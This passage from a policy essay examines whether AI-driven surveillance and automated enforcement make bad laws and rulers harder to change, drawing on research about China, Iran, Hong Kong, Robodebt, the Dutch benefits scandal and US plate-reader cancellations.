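In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects for 32 months, before and after the PRISM story broke in June 2013. Views dropped by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on how he measured the change, and the trend went from rising to falling. Comparison sets of less sensitive articles showed no similar change. Reading these articles was legal throughout, so hearing about surveillance appears to have put some readers off, though most of the reading continued.

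In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. Some had first read reminders that the government might monitor what they did online. The reminders mainly affected people who thought such surveillance was justified, making them less willing to speak when they believed that most others disagreed with them. This suggests that surveillance can discourage speech even among people who approve of it.

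Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied a much harsher case in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021). They compared neighbouring East German counties on either side of regional borders, where the Stasi had recruited informants at different rates for administrative reasons. People in counties that had had more informants trusted each other and public institutions less, even after German reunification. This matters for protest because organisers need to trust people they don't know well.

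All three studies support the claim that surveillance changes behaviour. But Marlinspike's argument is about relationships and habits, which may be harder to deter than reading or commenting. Avoiding an article about al-Qaeda is a small sacrifice, and people have taken considerable risks for love under much worse governments. Automatic punishment would presumably deter more people than a news story about the National Security Agency did, but we can only guess how many more.

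### A protest of 100 people

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains why even a slight increase in caution can matter a lot when people decide what to do based on what others do.

Imagine 100 people in a square, each willing to protest once enough others are protesting. The first will protest alone, the second needs one other protester, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. When the first person starts, the second joins, then the third, and soon all 100 are protesting.

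Now suppose that new cameras make everyone slightly more cautious, so that each person waits for one more protester before joining. Even the boldest person now needs someone else to start, so nobody does. The protest goes from 100 people to none, although their grievances haven't changed.

Police could also detain one person without changing anyone's threshold. If they detain the person who would join only after 50 others had, the first 50 people still protest, but the next person needs 51 others and doesn't join. Without surveillance, the police would have little idea whom to detain.

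The economics site Econlib (2014) describes people who will resist an unjust law if, and only if, resisting puts little burden on them. They probably make up a large part of most movements, and they are the first to stay home when the burden grows.

The same arithmetic can work against the government. If a visitor who doesn't care about cameras starts protesting in the cautious crowd, the person who needs one companion joins, then the person who needs two, until all 100 have joined. One reckless person may therefore be enough to start a mass protest in a state that has silenced everyone. A single person has less effect on a real crowd, because people don't see an exact count and they care more about their friends than about strangers.

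The economist Timur Kuran added that nobody knows where the thresholds are, because people who fear punishment hide what they think. He calls this preference falsification. Each person sees a public that seems content and concludes that few others would join a revolt. Two countries can look equally calm even if one is stable and the other is close to revolt. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran cites a survey asking East Germans whether, a year before their revolution, they had expected it. Only 5% said yes, another 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

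The Stasi also failed to foresee the 1989 uprising in East Germany, despite its many informants. AI that reads private messages might give a government a better idea of who is close to protesting, while the public would know no more than before. That would remove some of the surprise on which uprisings have depended. But people who know that the government reads their messages will start lying in them too, so the government's information could get worse as it reads more. Sudden protests are still possible under heavy surveillance, as China's 2022 protests showed. This model of uprisings can't predict when one will start, or whether it will start before the government finds the person who would trigger it.

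### Would strict enforcement get bad laws repealed?

In his first inaugural address, in 1869, Ulysses S. Grant said he knew no way to get bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution."

In *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, published by Anchoring Truths, the lawyer Steven Foster describes a modern version of the argument that strict enforcement gets bad laws changed, then argues against it. The argument goes that if cameras ticketed every driver who went one mile per hour over the limit, voters would complain until their representatives raised the limit. The same pressure would change other laws that are outdated or far too broad, leaving a shorter and fairer legal code that the government could apply to everybody alike.

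Rich suggests that people may put up with a law against some vice because they understand that the police won't enforce it fully, and that they may resist once the offence becomes impossible to commit. On this view, incomplete enforcement keeps bad laws in place because it spares most voters from the consequences.

Blasphemy laws offer some support. Custers uses them as an example of healthy legal evolution, since many Western countries stopped enforcing them in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them. But "later" could mean decades. Denmark had charged nobody with blasphemy since 1971 when, in February 2017, prosecutors charged a man who had burned a Quran and posted the video online. Parliament abolished the law within four months. (In 2023 it passed a new one against burning holy books, under pressure from abroad.)

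Gaps in enforcement also let officials decide who benefits from them. Dickinson, who opposes most new technology laws, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that having to choose which violations to pursue allows bias and politics to influence enforcement. He quotes a warning from Robert Jackson, later a Supreme Court justice, that a prosecutor "will pick people he thinks he should get". The marijuana figures suggest how such choices can turn out. In *Falling Short in the Data Age* (2019), Oei and Ring call the leeway created by non-enforcement a "space to fall short". Wealthy people with good lawyers probably have more of it. For this reason, some legal scholars have favoured building rules into roads, buildings and software, as with a speed bump, which applies to every driver alike.

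William Stuntz, a scholar of criminal law, considered requiring governments to punish the crimes that their legislatures create, but concluded that this was impossible, according to First Things' *Criminal Justice Reform*. AI makes it more feasible, at least for offences that a camera or database can detect. Mulligan also argues, in Rich's account, that people should separate their objections to a law from their objections to the technology that enforces it, so if the sodomy law was the problem, the remedy was to repeal it.

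All of this assumes that enforcement would be equal, but a government could write exceptions for its friends into software that outsiders cannot inspect. Foster's own objections are that a would-be tyrant would inherit the whole system, and that no written law is precise enough to be applied without the judgment of prosecutors, juries and judges.

### Who bears the enforcement?

Voters harmed by a law can also get relief for themselves without getting it repealed. Georgia's sodomy law applied to everyone, including married couples. If the state had enforced it strictly and equally in 1986, it would have prosecuted a large share of its own voters, and the legislature would surely have acted within weeks.

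Strict enforcement of a sodomy law that covered everyone might have led legislators to narrow the law instead of repealing it. Texas had such a law, and in 1970 a federal court ruled against applying it to married couples. Three years later, the legislature legalised the conduct between men and women but kept it criminal for same-sex couples. After that, strict enforcement would have put no pressure on most Texan voters, because it would have affected only a small minority that most of the public disapproved of. Marlinspike's argument is most convincing in cases like this.

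So Grant's rule works best for laws like speed limits, where the penalties fall on a broad public that can vote, sue and tell who is responsible. It works poorly when the people punished are few, unpopular or without political rights. Custers makes this point about apartheid South Africa, where the procedures for changing the law were as unfair as the law itself, and people needed some disobedience to be included in negotiations. Strict enforcement of a bad criminal law can also take away its victims' right to vote. In 2024, about 4 million Americans could not vote because of a felony conviction.

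People who can't vote can still benefit if voters see how a law treats them and object. In 1854 federal troops marched Anthony Burns, who had escaped from slavery, through a crowd of perhaps 50,000 people in Boston and put him on a ship back to Virginia. The Fugitive Slave Act did not let him testify. The sight turned many moderate citizens against the act, and Massachusetts soon passed a law to obstruct it, though Congress did not repeal it until 1864, during the Civil War. Automated enforcement would rarely provoke this kind of public reaction, because few people would see an account being frozen or a permit being refused.

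The chance of correcting a bad law also depends heavily on whether people are already breaking it when strict enforcement begins. Drivers who have always gone slightly over the limit know what they are losing and will fight to keep it. Marlinspike's imaginary Minnesota had perfect enforcement from its founding, so nobody there had an existing practice to defend. Rich also warns that people who grow up with an offence made impossible may come to obey without thinking. AI enforcement that arrives now would meet organised resistance from people who already smoke marijuana or speed, but nobody would defend a practice that has not been tried yet, even if people fifty years from now might have come to value it.

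## What has AI surveillance done in authoritarian states?

Chinese police departments began buying facial recognition in bulk in the mid-2010s, so researchers have about ten years of evidence on premise 3, the claim that laws become harder to change and rulers harder to remove once enforcement gaps close. China has no competitive national elections, and its courts answer to the Communist Party, so people who object to a law or a ruler can mainly protest, quietly break rules or emigrate. Protest is the easiest of these to count.

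### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

The most careful estimate comes from *AI-tocracy*, a paper by four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) that compared China's prefectures, each usually a city and the countryside around it. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government purchase contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies.

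They first asked whether unrest leads police to buy the technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by about 18 incidents (one standard deviation), its facial recognition purchases for public security rose the next quarter by roughly 0.7 contracts (about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases hardly rose before unrest, so the police seem to have been responding to it.

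A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, so the economists turned to the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on police budgets. They used an algorithm to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. When they counted only the unrest these conditions predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

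The economists also used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they have had most trouble, so a direct comparison would mislead. The economists instead measured how much unrest rose in each prefecture during the kind of weather that usually goes with it. Where police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition software than average, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller than normal. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect was about half its normal size. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference.

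Software bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the police had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the calmer prefectures were simply richer or better run. The estimate of "a quarter" is rough, with a statistical margin that runs from almost nothing to about half. People whose decision to protest depends on the weather are also probably not the most determined protesters, and facial recognition may deter them far more easily than it deters someone who has lost their life savings.

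In the same study, police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The software seems to have replaced some of the officers who would otherwise have faced crowds and could have refused to act against them.

Security contracts also helped the companies that won them. After winning a first contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products over the next two years, a rise of nearly half, many of them for commercial customers. Such companies also became more likely to export. The title *AI-tocracy* refers to this loop, in which spending on repression funds technology that makes later repression cheaper. But Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability comes mainly from AI, at least not yet. The Communist Party had already been in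 power for 65 years when their data begin.

Later work has mostly added context to this estimate. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance still depends above all on the party's organisation and its large network of informants, with technology as a supplement. The 2023 study also covers only the period before language models could read messages in bulk. People working for the Chinese state now appear to use these models. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that was misusing its Claude models. The disclosure does not show how much protest such tools prevent.

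### Repression that starts before the protest

Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu's *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) uses game theory to model a government and an opposition group. The government can act against opponents before they organise, which the paper calls preventive repression, or respond to what they do. The group decides how much effort to put into organising. Better surveillance makes preventive repression more effective, so the government does more of it. The group then expects to fail more often and tries less hard. Abuses rise while visible protest falls, so a low count of protests may be a result of more repression.

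The prediction holds only where the technology helps the police more than it helps their opponents, and phones and social media have greatly helped both. Xinjiang, in western China, comes closest to the model. Police there fed checkpoint records, phone data and biometrics into a system that selected people for investigation, most of whom had committed no crime. According to a leaked official bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials detained 15,683 of them in camps, which the government called vocational training, and placed another 706 under criminal detention.

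Automation did not reduce the need for staff in Xinjiang. The regional government advertised roughly 100,000 police and security jobs in the year to mid-2017, because people had to visit, question and guard everyone the software flagged. The lower police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found may therefore apply only where a government wants to keep order, not where it wants to detain a large part of a population.

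### Do dictatorships now last longer?

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) examines two separate questions in dictatorships around the world between 2001 and 2017: whether digital repression reduces protest and whether it keeps rulers in power. Its measure of digital repression is a score based on experts' ratings of six government practices, including censoring social media, monitoring it and shutting down the internet. When a dictatorship's score rose, protest became less likely the following year. Torture and political imprisonment also increased, so governments seem to have used digital tools to target violence more precisely, not to replace it.

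One example is Cambodia, where thousands protested against a fraudulent election in 2013. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafes, set up a team to watch its online critics and gave itself more control over telecoms companies. Recorded protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also sent security forces against the crowds, and in 2017 a court dissolved the main opposition party, so the fall may have had little to do with these online controls.

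They found a small, statistically insignificant link between digital repression and longer-lasting rule, and they write that they cannot tell whether it is causal. The figures readers tend to remember come from *The Digital Dictators*, an article the same three published that year in *Foreign Affairs*. The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and nearly 25 years since 2000.

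That jump would probably have been about as large without the internet. Coups brought down about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. Many of the older coups replaced one short-lived junta with another, so fewer coups meant fewer short-lived regimes to lower the average. For example, if ten dictatorships each last 40 years and thirty juntas each last two years, the average is 11.5 years. With only five juntas, the average rises to about 27 years, even though no regime lasts longer than before.

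The later figure also includes regimes that were old before digital tools existed. In the dataset, China's regime begins in 1949, Saudi Arabia's in 1927 and Oman's in 1741. Secure governments may also have more money to spend on surveillance, which would make the tools look more effective than they are, though the bias would run the other way if frightened governments are the most eager to buy them.

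High scores have not protected every government. Tunisia's government had the third-highest average in the study, behind North Korea's and Turkmenistan's, and protesters overthrew it in 2011. Two others in the top fifteen have fallen since the study's data end. Sudan's army removed Omar al-Bashir in 2019 after months of demonstrations, and Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled a student-led uprising in 2024 even though her government had cut off the internet for days. None of the three governments had anything like China's camera network. The score measures censorship and shutdowns much more than AI, so it is weak evidence of what happens to a government that combines them with AI.

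### What China's protests can and cannot change

AI surveillance has not closed off protest in China, where such an effect should be visible. Freedom House, an American organisation that campaigns for democracy, has counted protests there since June 2022, using news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media. Its *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) had recorded 15,820 cases by the end of June 2026. *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025) recorded 1,392 in the third quarter of 2025, which was 45% more than a year earlier and the sixth year-on-year increase in a row.

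The count then fell to 846 cases in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, gives 948 for the third quarter, still a third fewer than the year before. Freedom House attributes much of the drop to censorship. On 12 February, China's internet regulator told social media companies to remove or hide posts that incite "negative feelings", and protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by an estimated 50% from March to June.

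A halving of posts could produce a fall of that size even if people protested as often as before, and it could also hide a real decline in protest. *AI-tocracy* relied on Chinese censors mostly leaving local unrest alone, which is much less true in 2026, so studies like it are now harder to repeat. Censorship may also discourage protest directly, since people in the threshold model cannot respond to protesters they never hear about.

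Most of the recorded protests concern money, homes and land. In the second quarter of 2026, homeowners led 36% of them, workers 24% and rural residents 18%. Homeowners increasingly complain that property management companies charge unreasonable fees or spend shared maintenance funds without permission. The national urban renewal plan for 2026 to 2030 makes regulating these companies a priority, and Shanghai has issued rules to make their fees more transparent. It isn't clear that the protests caused these changes, but officials evidently knew about the problem and tried to fix it, which is a limited form of course correction.

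Chinese law lets homeowners form committees to deal with shared problems, but local authorities and management companies often obstruct them, and Freedom House notes that the Communist Party treats independent organisations as potential political threats. The authorities also suppress protests when they grow. In June 2026, animal rights activists in Chongqing found evidence that a local man had adopted cats and dogs to abuse and kill them. People gathered outside his building, and after police detained some of them, more residents joined. On the fourth day the authorities broke up the protest and deleted hashtags about it.

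According to the British government's *Country policy and information note* (2026), the Chinese authorities stop tolerating protests when they challenge the party's leadership. Civicus Monitor's *China*, an October 2026 update from a group that tracks civil liberties, reports that protests do occur, but that the authorities quickly repress them and have closed critical civil society groups. Many separate disputes about wages and fees threaten the party much less than an organisation that could connect them.

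### The end of zero-COVID

China came close to pervasive enforcement during the pandemic. From 2020, phone apps gave people a green, yellow or red health code, and they needed a green one to take a train or enter most public buildings. The codes were only partly automated, and neighbourhood workers enforced many of the lockdowns in person, but few people in a Chinese city could ignore the rules for long.

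Officials in Henan province soon used the codes against protesters. In April 2022, several rural banks there froze their customers' deposits. When depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in June to demand their money, their codes turned red, although they were not infected and had no known contact with anyone who was. A red code barred a person from trains and hotels and could mean quarantine, so officials could stop a protest without arresting anyone. Using a monitoring system for purposes beyond the one that justified it is called function creep.

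The trick worked only briefly. Depositors posted screenshots, state newspapers joined in the criticism, and an official inquiry found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. The city punished five officials. On 10 July a crowd gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes beat some of the protesters. The next day regulators said they would start repaying customers, beginning with the smallest accounts. The depositors were aggrieved enough to cross the country and protest despite a system that could see and block each of them. It helped that the abuse was obvious and that they wanted their money back, not a new government.

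Opposition to zero-COVID grew through 2022. On 13 October Peng Lifa hung banners from a bridge in Beijing, attacking the lockdowns and calling for Xi Jinping's removal. On 24 November a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Ürümqi, which had been under lockdown for months, and many Chinese believed that the restrictions had slowed the escape or the rescue. Over the next few days crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest without writing anything that could be censored. On 7 December the government dropped most of the policy.

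The protests were one of several pressures on the government. It had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, the economy was suffering, and the Omicron variant was spreading faster than testing could track. Nobody outside the leadership knows how much the protests mattered. They may have brought the decision forward by weeks, or persuaded officials to abandon the policy all at once.

Zero-COVID also fits Grant's argument for strict enforcement better than almost any American example, because the rules applied to nearly everyone, including the middle class and the families of officials. The camps in Xinjiang, which confined an unpopular minority, drew no comparable protests from the rest of the country.

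The change came late. Many elderly people had not had enough vaccine doses, and hospitals had little time to prepare. A study in *JAMA Network Open* estimated about 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the two months after the policy ended. If successful correction requires tolerable harm, this is a poor example of it, even though the law changed quickly in the end.

Surveillance was more useful to the police after the protests. They used phone location data to find people who had been near the demonstrations, then telephoned or visited them, and held some for months. Peng disappeared into custody on the day of his protest, and Civicus Monitor reports that he received a nine-year sentence in July 2025. Within eight weeks of his banners appearing, the government had done much of what he asked for on COVID. Xi began a third term as president three months later.

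This is the clearest evidence for separating the power to change a policy from the power to change who decides it, which premise 3 joins together. Chinese people could still get a disastrous policy changed, partly because it was also hurting the government, but they had no way to change who made the decision. This fits the version of the worry in which correction depends on the rulers' consent.

### Iran and Hong Kong

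Iran shows that automatic detection can fail to make people obey even a law that the rulers care about. Women have had to cover their hair in public since the early 1980s. After Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in September 2022, protests spread across the country and many women stopped complying. In April 2023 the police began using cameras to photograph unveiled women in cars and matching the number plates to the owners. In two months they sent almost a million warnings by text message but impounded only about 2,000 cars.

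The gap between those two figures explains much of what followed. The cameras made it easy to detect a woman without a headscarf, but the police still had to seize the car, store it and deal with an angry family, and in some cities they had to do this for a large share of the women. Parliament then passed a harsher law with heavy fines and long prison terms, due to take effect in December 2024. The Supreme National Security Council stopped it, apparently from fear of renewed unrest. President Masoud Pezeshkian had also objected to it. By 2025 uncovered women were a common sight in Tehran, although the older law remained in force and women in Isfahan were still receiving warning texts that spring.

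So a fairly good attempt at detection did not end the quiet rule-breaking that Marlinspike expected perfect detection to eliminate. The women were numerous, lived in every kind of family and already knew what they would lose. After a million warnings and few penalties, they may have learned that the government would not carry out its threats.

But the rulers used force when their own position was threatened. When protests over the collapsing currency turned into nationwide demonstrations against the government in January 2026, the authorities shut down almost all internet access. Soldiers obeyed their orders, and security forces killed thousands of people, mainly by shooting them.

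Hong Kong had a similar split before it had the cameras. In 2019 huge marches forced the government to withdraw a bill allowing extradition to mainland China. The marchers also wanted free elections, but Beijing responded with a national security law in 2020 and election rules in 2021 that let only approved "patriots" stand. Police arrested leading opposition politicians, and parties and newspapers closed. The crackdown relied on ordinary police work and willing courts.

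Hong Kong's AI surveillance network doesn't explain the present calm, since little organised opposition was left by the time it arrived. Police had about 4,000 cameras in the network in 2025 and plan to have 60,000 by 2028, with facial recognition, or one for every 125 residents. In September 2026 the government also announced plans for an AI-powered "City Brain", according to Human Rights in China. The cameras would have their effect when people try to organise again, because they could make it harder to protest anonymously. The crowds of 2019 relied on masks and sheer numbers to stay anonymous, and some protesters pulled down lampposts they suspected of containing facial recognition.

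Even small gatherings carry a serious risk. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) reports that police arrested eight people in September 2026 over a commemoration of a 2019 incident at Prince Edward station, including a journalist filming the event. It also describes findings by the campaign group Tibet Watch, which used police purchasing records to show that drones are in use across Tibet, especially in areas prone to protest. Police there seem to be buying drones for the same reason as the police in *AI-tocracy*, but outsiders have almost no way to measure what happens afterwards.

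### Which governments gain the most?

If established dictatorships were already good at staying in power, AI may matter more to governments that are only now becoming autocratic. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) make this case in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, an essay for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). China spent decades building neighbourhood committees, local party cells and community police stations before adding digital tools. A government that is only starting to become autocratic lacks that structure and could never have built it quickly, but it can buy cameras, databases and software as a package. For such a government, they argue, AI is more of a help than a constraint.

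They are more doubtful about what the tools have done for China. Surveillance makes organising harder, but it doesn't resolve complaints about unpaid wages or polluted water, and people who know that the state is watching and censoring them may trust it less. Deleting a post can also alert readers that something happened. As evidence, they cite the China Dissent Monitor's finding that protest had continued to rise. That was true up to late 2025, but the recorded numbers had fallen sharply by the time the essay appeared in June 2026. One of the essay's authors, Kevin Slaten, has led the monitor's research, so the essay is not an independent reading of the data. A rising count also cannot show how many protests there would have been without the cameras, the question Beraja and colleagues tried to answer.

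Trade data give some support to the argument about newer autocracies. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists as *AI-tocracy*, finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, especially in years when they have domestic unrest. These governments do not show the same preference for other advanced Chinese technology or for American AI. The imports also tend to coincide with a decline in the quality of the importing country's institutions. This does not establish that the imports cause the decline, because governments that are already weakening their courts and elections might also buy surveillance technology.

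The packages may also disappoint the governments that buy them. In China, cameras without software had no measurable effect, and software without officers to follow up would probably not do much either. A government that buys the equipment but lacks dependable police or local party workers gets a weaker version of the Chinese system. That may be enough for leaders who still face elections, because they can benefit from watching a few hundred journalists, judges and opposition organisers, which takes far fewer people than watching everyone.

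A surveillance system can outlast the government that installed it. Carrozza and colleagues point out that once officials have connected a facial recognition network to the national identity database, the network is difficult to remove, no matter who is in power. Ecuador began installing a Chinese-made camera system in 2011 under President Rafael Correa, officially to fight crime. The footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of following and intimidating Correa's opponents. Correa left office in 2017, and his successor, Lenín Moreno, ordered an investigation of the agency's abuses. When the *New York Times* looked into the system in 2019, the agency was still receiving the video.

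## Have democracies been able to undo automated enforcement?

Ecuador elected a new president who distrusted the agency that received the video, yet the cameras stayed connected. Other democracies have done better. A court case ended an Australian scheme that used software to issue debts, and nearly 300 American local governments have decided to give up their licence-plate readers since the start of 2025. But over the same period, British police have put live facial recognition on more streets, and US immigration officials have gained access to tax and health insurance records.

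Most of the reversals changed how governments catch people without changing the law. Australians must still repay benefits they weren't entitled to, and running a red light is still illegal in towns that took down their cameras. So these cases are mainly evidence about whether a society can reopen an enforcement gap after closing it. If it usually can within a few years, pervasive enforcement is less likely to keep a bad law in place for long.

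### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

In 2016 Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, began using software to find people who had under-reported their wages while on benefits, a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and spent the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no wages. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person seemed to have hidden that amount every fortnight while unemployed. Centrelink then demanded repayment unless the person could find old payslips to disprove the debt.

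Centrelink's staff had been checking about 20,000 of these mismatches a year, but by early 2017 the software was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

The method was unlawful, and officials had early warnings. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal and kept sending letters. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other people with debts had little chance of hearing about the ruling.

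Victoria Legal Aid eventually challenged individual debts in the Federal Court. The government cancelled the first client's debt before a judge could rule on it. In November 2019 it conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and stopped relying on averages alone. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. It repaid roughly A$750 million, added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

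Centrelink still matches incomes. It now receives payroll data from employers for each pay period, which Robodebt lacked, so it can detect real under-reporting much better.

In the Netherlands the accusations went on longer, and people made more of the decisions. The tax authority could reclaim a family's whole childcare allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 a risk-scoring model that used Dutch citizenship as one indicator helped select which claims officials would check. In 2014 officials stopped payments to about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, many of them with Turkish or Moroccan backgrounds.

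The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, two years after the national ombudsman condemned the treatment of the Eindhoven families. The families' lawyer, reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and two members of parliament kept asking for documents. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

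The tax authority had also kept a list of about 270,000 people it suspected of fraud, many on thin evidence. It shut the list down in 2020, but it had already passed some names to other public bodies.

Automation may have made Robodebt easier to stop than the Dutch system. All the averaged debts relied on the same faulty arithmetic, so conceding one case made the others very hard to defend. Dutch officials gave each family its own reasons, and for years each family looked like a separate case. Elections did little in either country. Australians re-elected the government in May 2019 while Robodebt was running, and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, won another election two months after his cabinet resigned.

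### When drivers object

Most drivers ticketed by red-light cameras did run the light, so false accusations matter less here. Drivers resent the enforcement itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted about 540 American communities with red-light cameras in 2012 and about 420 in 2018, and its count has since fallen below 350. This fits Grant's argument about strict enforcement fairly well, because the fines fall on a broad public that votes. However, voters generally removed only the cameras and left the law against running red lights in place.

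Houston needed two attempts to remove its red-light cameras. Voters rejected them in November 2010, four years after the city installed them, and the city switched them off. The supplier's contract had years left to run, and in June 2011 a federal judge ruled the vote invalid because opponents had petitioned for it too late. The city turned the cameras back on in July, but the council abolished the programme in August after a public outcry. The city later agreed to pay the supplier up to $4.8 million. Texas banned red-light cameras in 2019 but exempted towns with existing contracts, and a few kept ticketing drivers for years.

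Taking down the cameras may not have corrected a mistake. Researchers at the Insurance Institute compared 14 cities that had switched off their red-light cameras with cities that kept them, and estimated that switching them off raised fatal red-light crashes by 30%. The economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher found that in Houston the cameras prevented some side-on collisions but caused other kinds because drivers braked hard, with no clear overall gain in safety. Meanwhile, speed cameras have spread to more than 200 communities.

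### American towns and their plate readers

Flock Safety makes cameras that photograph every passing car and record its plate, colour, make and bumper stickers. Police can search the records from other towns as well as their own. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies have contracts with Flock (Michigan Public, 2026). The cameras detect almost everyone on the road but issue no fines, so police still decide whom to pursue.

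The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, counted 284 local governments that had cancelled contracts for such cameras between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. The count excludes places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. Somewhat fewer had switched their cameras off by then, because some of the contracts run into 2027 and Newburgh, New York, is listed twice. Most of the cancellations are recent. Secure Justice, a group that opposes surveillance, recorded 90 in August 2026, about four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026).

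Many of the early campaigns grew out of a fear, which had some basis, that local cameras were helping President Trump's deportation programme. The ACLU's *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras* reports that audit logs campaigners obtained from Denver's police recorded more than 1,400 searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) since June 2024. In Pflugerville, Texas, a public records request revealed that over 400 agencies had used the city's system, although only 83 had permission.

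Conservatives also objected to plate readers. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who thought it was none of the government's business if someone drove to Buc-ee's, a chain of petrol stations. Florida barred plate readers from state highways on 31 August. Three days earlier, the governor of Texas had stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Just after that, the *Texas Tribune* reported that one agency had quietly spent $30 million on them from a tax on car insurance. Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, also charged a police officer with 100 felonies for misusing Flock data.

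Police themselves often decided to cancel. In eight of the 30 cancellations that the Institute for Justice lists for October 2026, a sheriff or police chief announced the decision, usually after complaints from residents. Some said they could no longer persuade the public to trust the system, while others wanted the money for something else.

Cancellations also encourage more cancellations, because Flock's network is worth less to each town as others leave. Richmond, Virginia, gave this as its reason for not renewing. Local governments are acting like the people in Granovetter's model of crowds, who wait for others to move first.

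### Getting the cameras down

Councils sometimes had trouble turning the system off after voting to do so. Dayton, Ohio, discovered that it had been sharing data, apparently by accident, for immigration enforcement and wanted to stop, and city workers put black bags over the cameras. 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags* reports that police weren't sure whether the cameras were still recording, and officials didn't know whether the contract let them take the cameras down.

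In Plymouth, Minnesota, the police chief had staff unplug the Flock cameras after the company ignored the city's cancellation notice, according to a report from The Drive quoted in Slashdot's *Flock Reinstalled Its Cameras After Another City Canceled Its Contract* (2026). Syracuse gave Flock 60 days to remove its license plate readers, and Central Current found them still up months later. Officials there would not say whether the readers were recording.

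Some cities that removed Flock's cameras later found that more had been installed. Cambridge, Massachusetts, removed its 16 cameras in October 2025. In late November, Flock technicians installed two more without telling the city, which then ended the contract. The city said the technicians were following a work order that Flock should have cancelled, according to Young Americans for Liberty, which campaigns against the cameras. TechRadar's *Flock’s controversial cameras were removed from this Californian city over privacy concerns* reports that cameras were also reinstalled in Grass Valley, California, allegedly because of one of Flock's automated systems. Both cases look more like carelessness than defiance, but a town that doesn't check may not learn that cameras have been reinstalled.

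In March 2026, the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) in California warned that once police build their daily work around one company's software, the city loses most of its power to demand changes. It said the city would have the most leverage before signing a contract.

A few places kept the surveillance and changed only the supplier. 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* reports that Axon, a large police contractor, sells cameras that attach to street lamps and blend in. The switch might satisfy people who objected to Flock's national network or its handling of data, but it would not help those who objected to the police recording every car.

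The cameras also have real uses. Flock told Axios that it had aided about a million police investigations in the past year and helped find about 10,000 missing people (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). These are the company's own figures, and police would have solved some of those cases anyway, but towns that give up the cameras probably lose some benefit, and several of their police chiefs said so.

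### Britain keeps adding cameras

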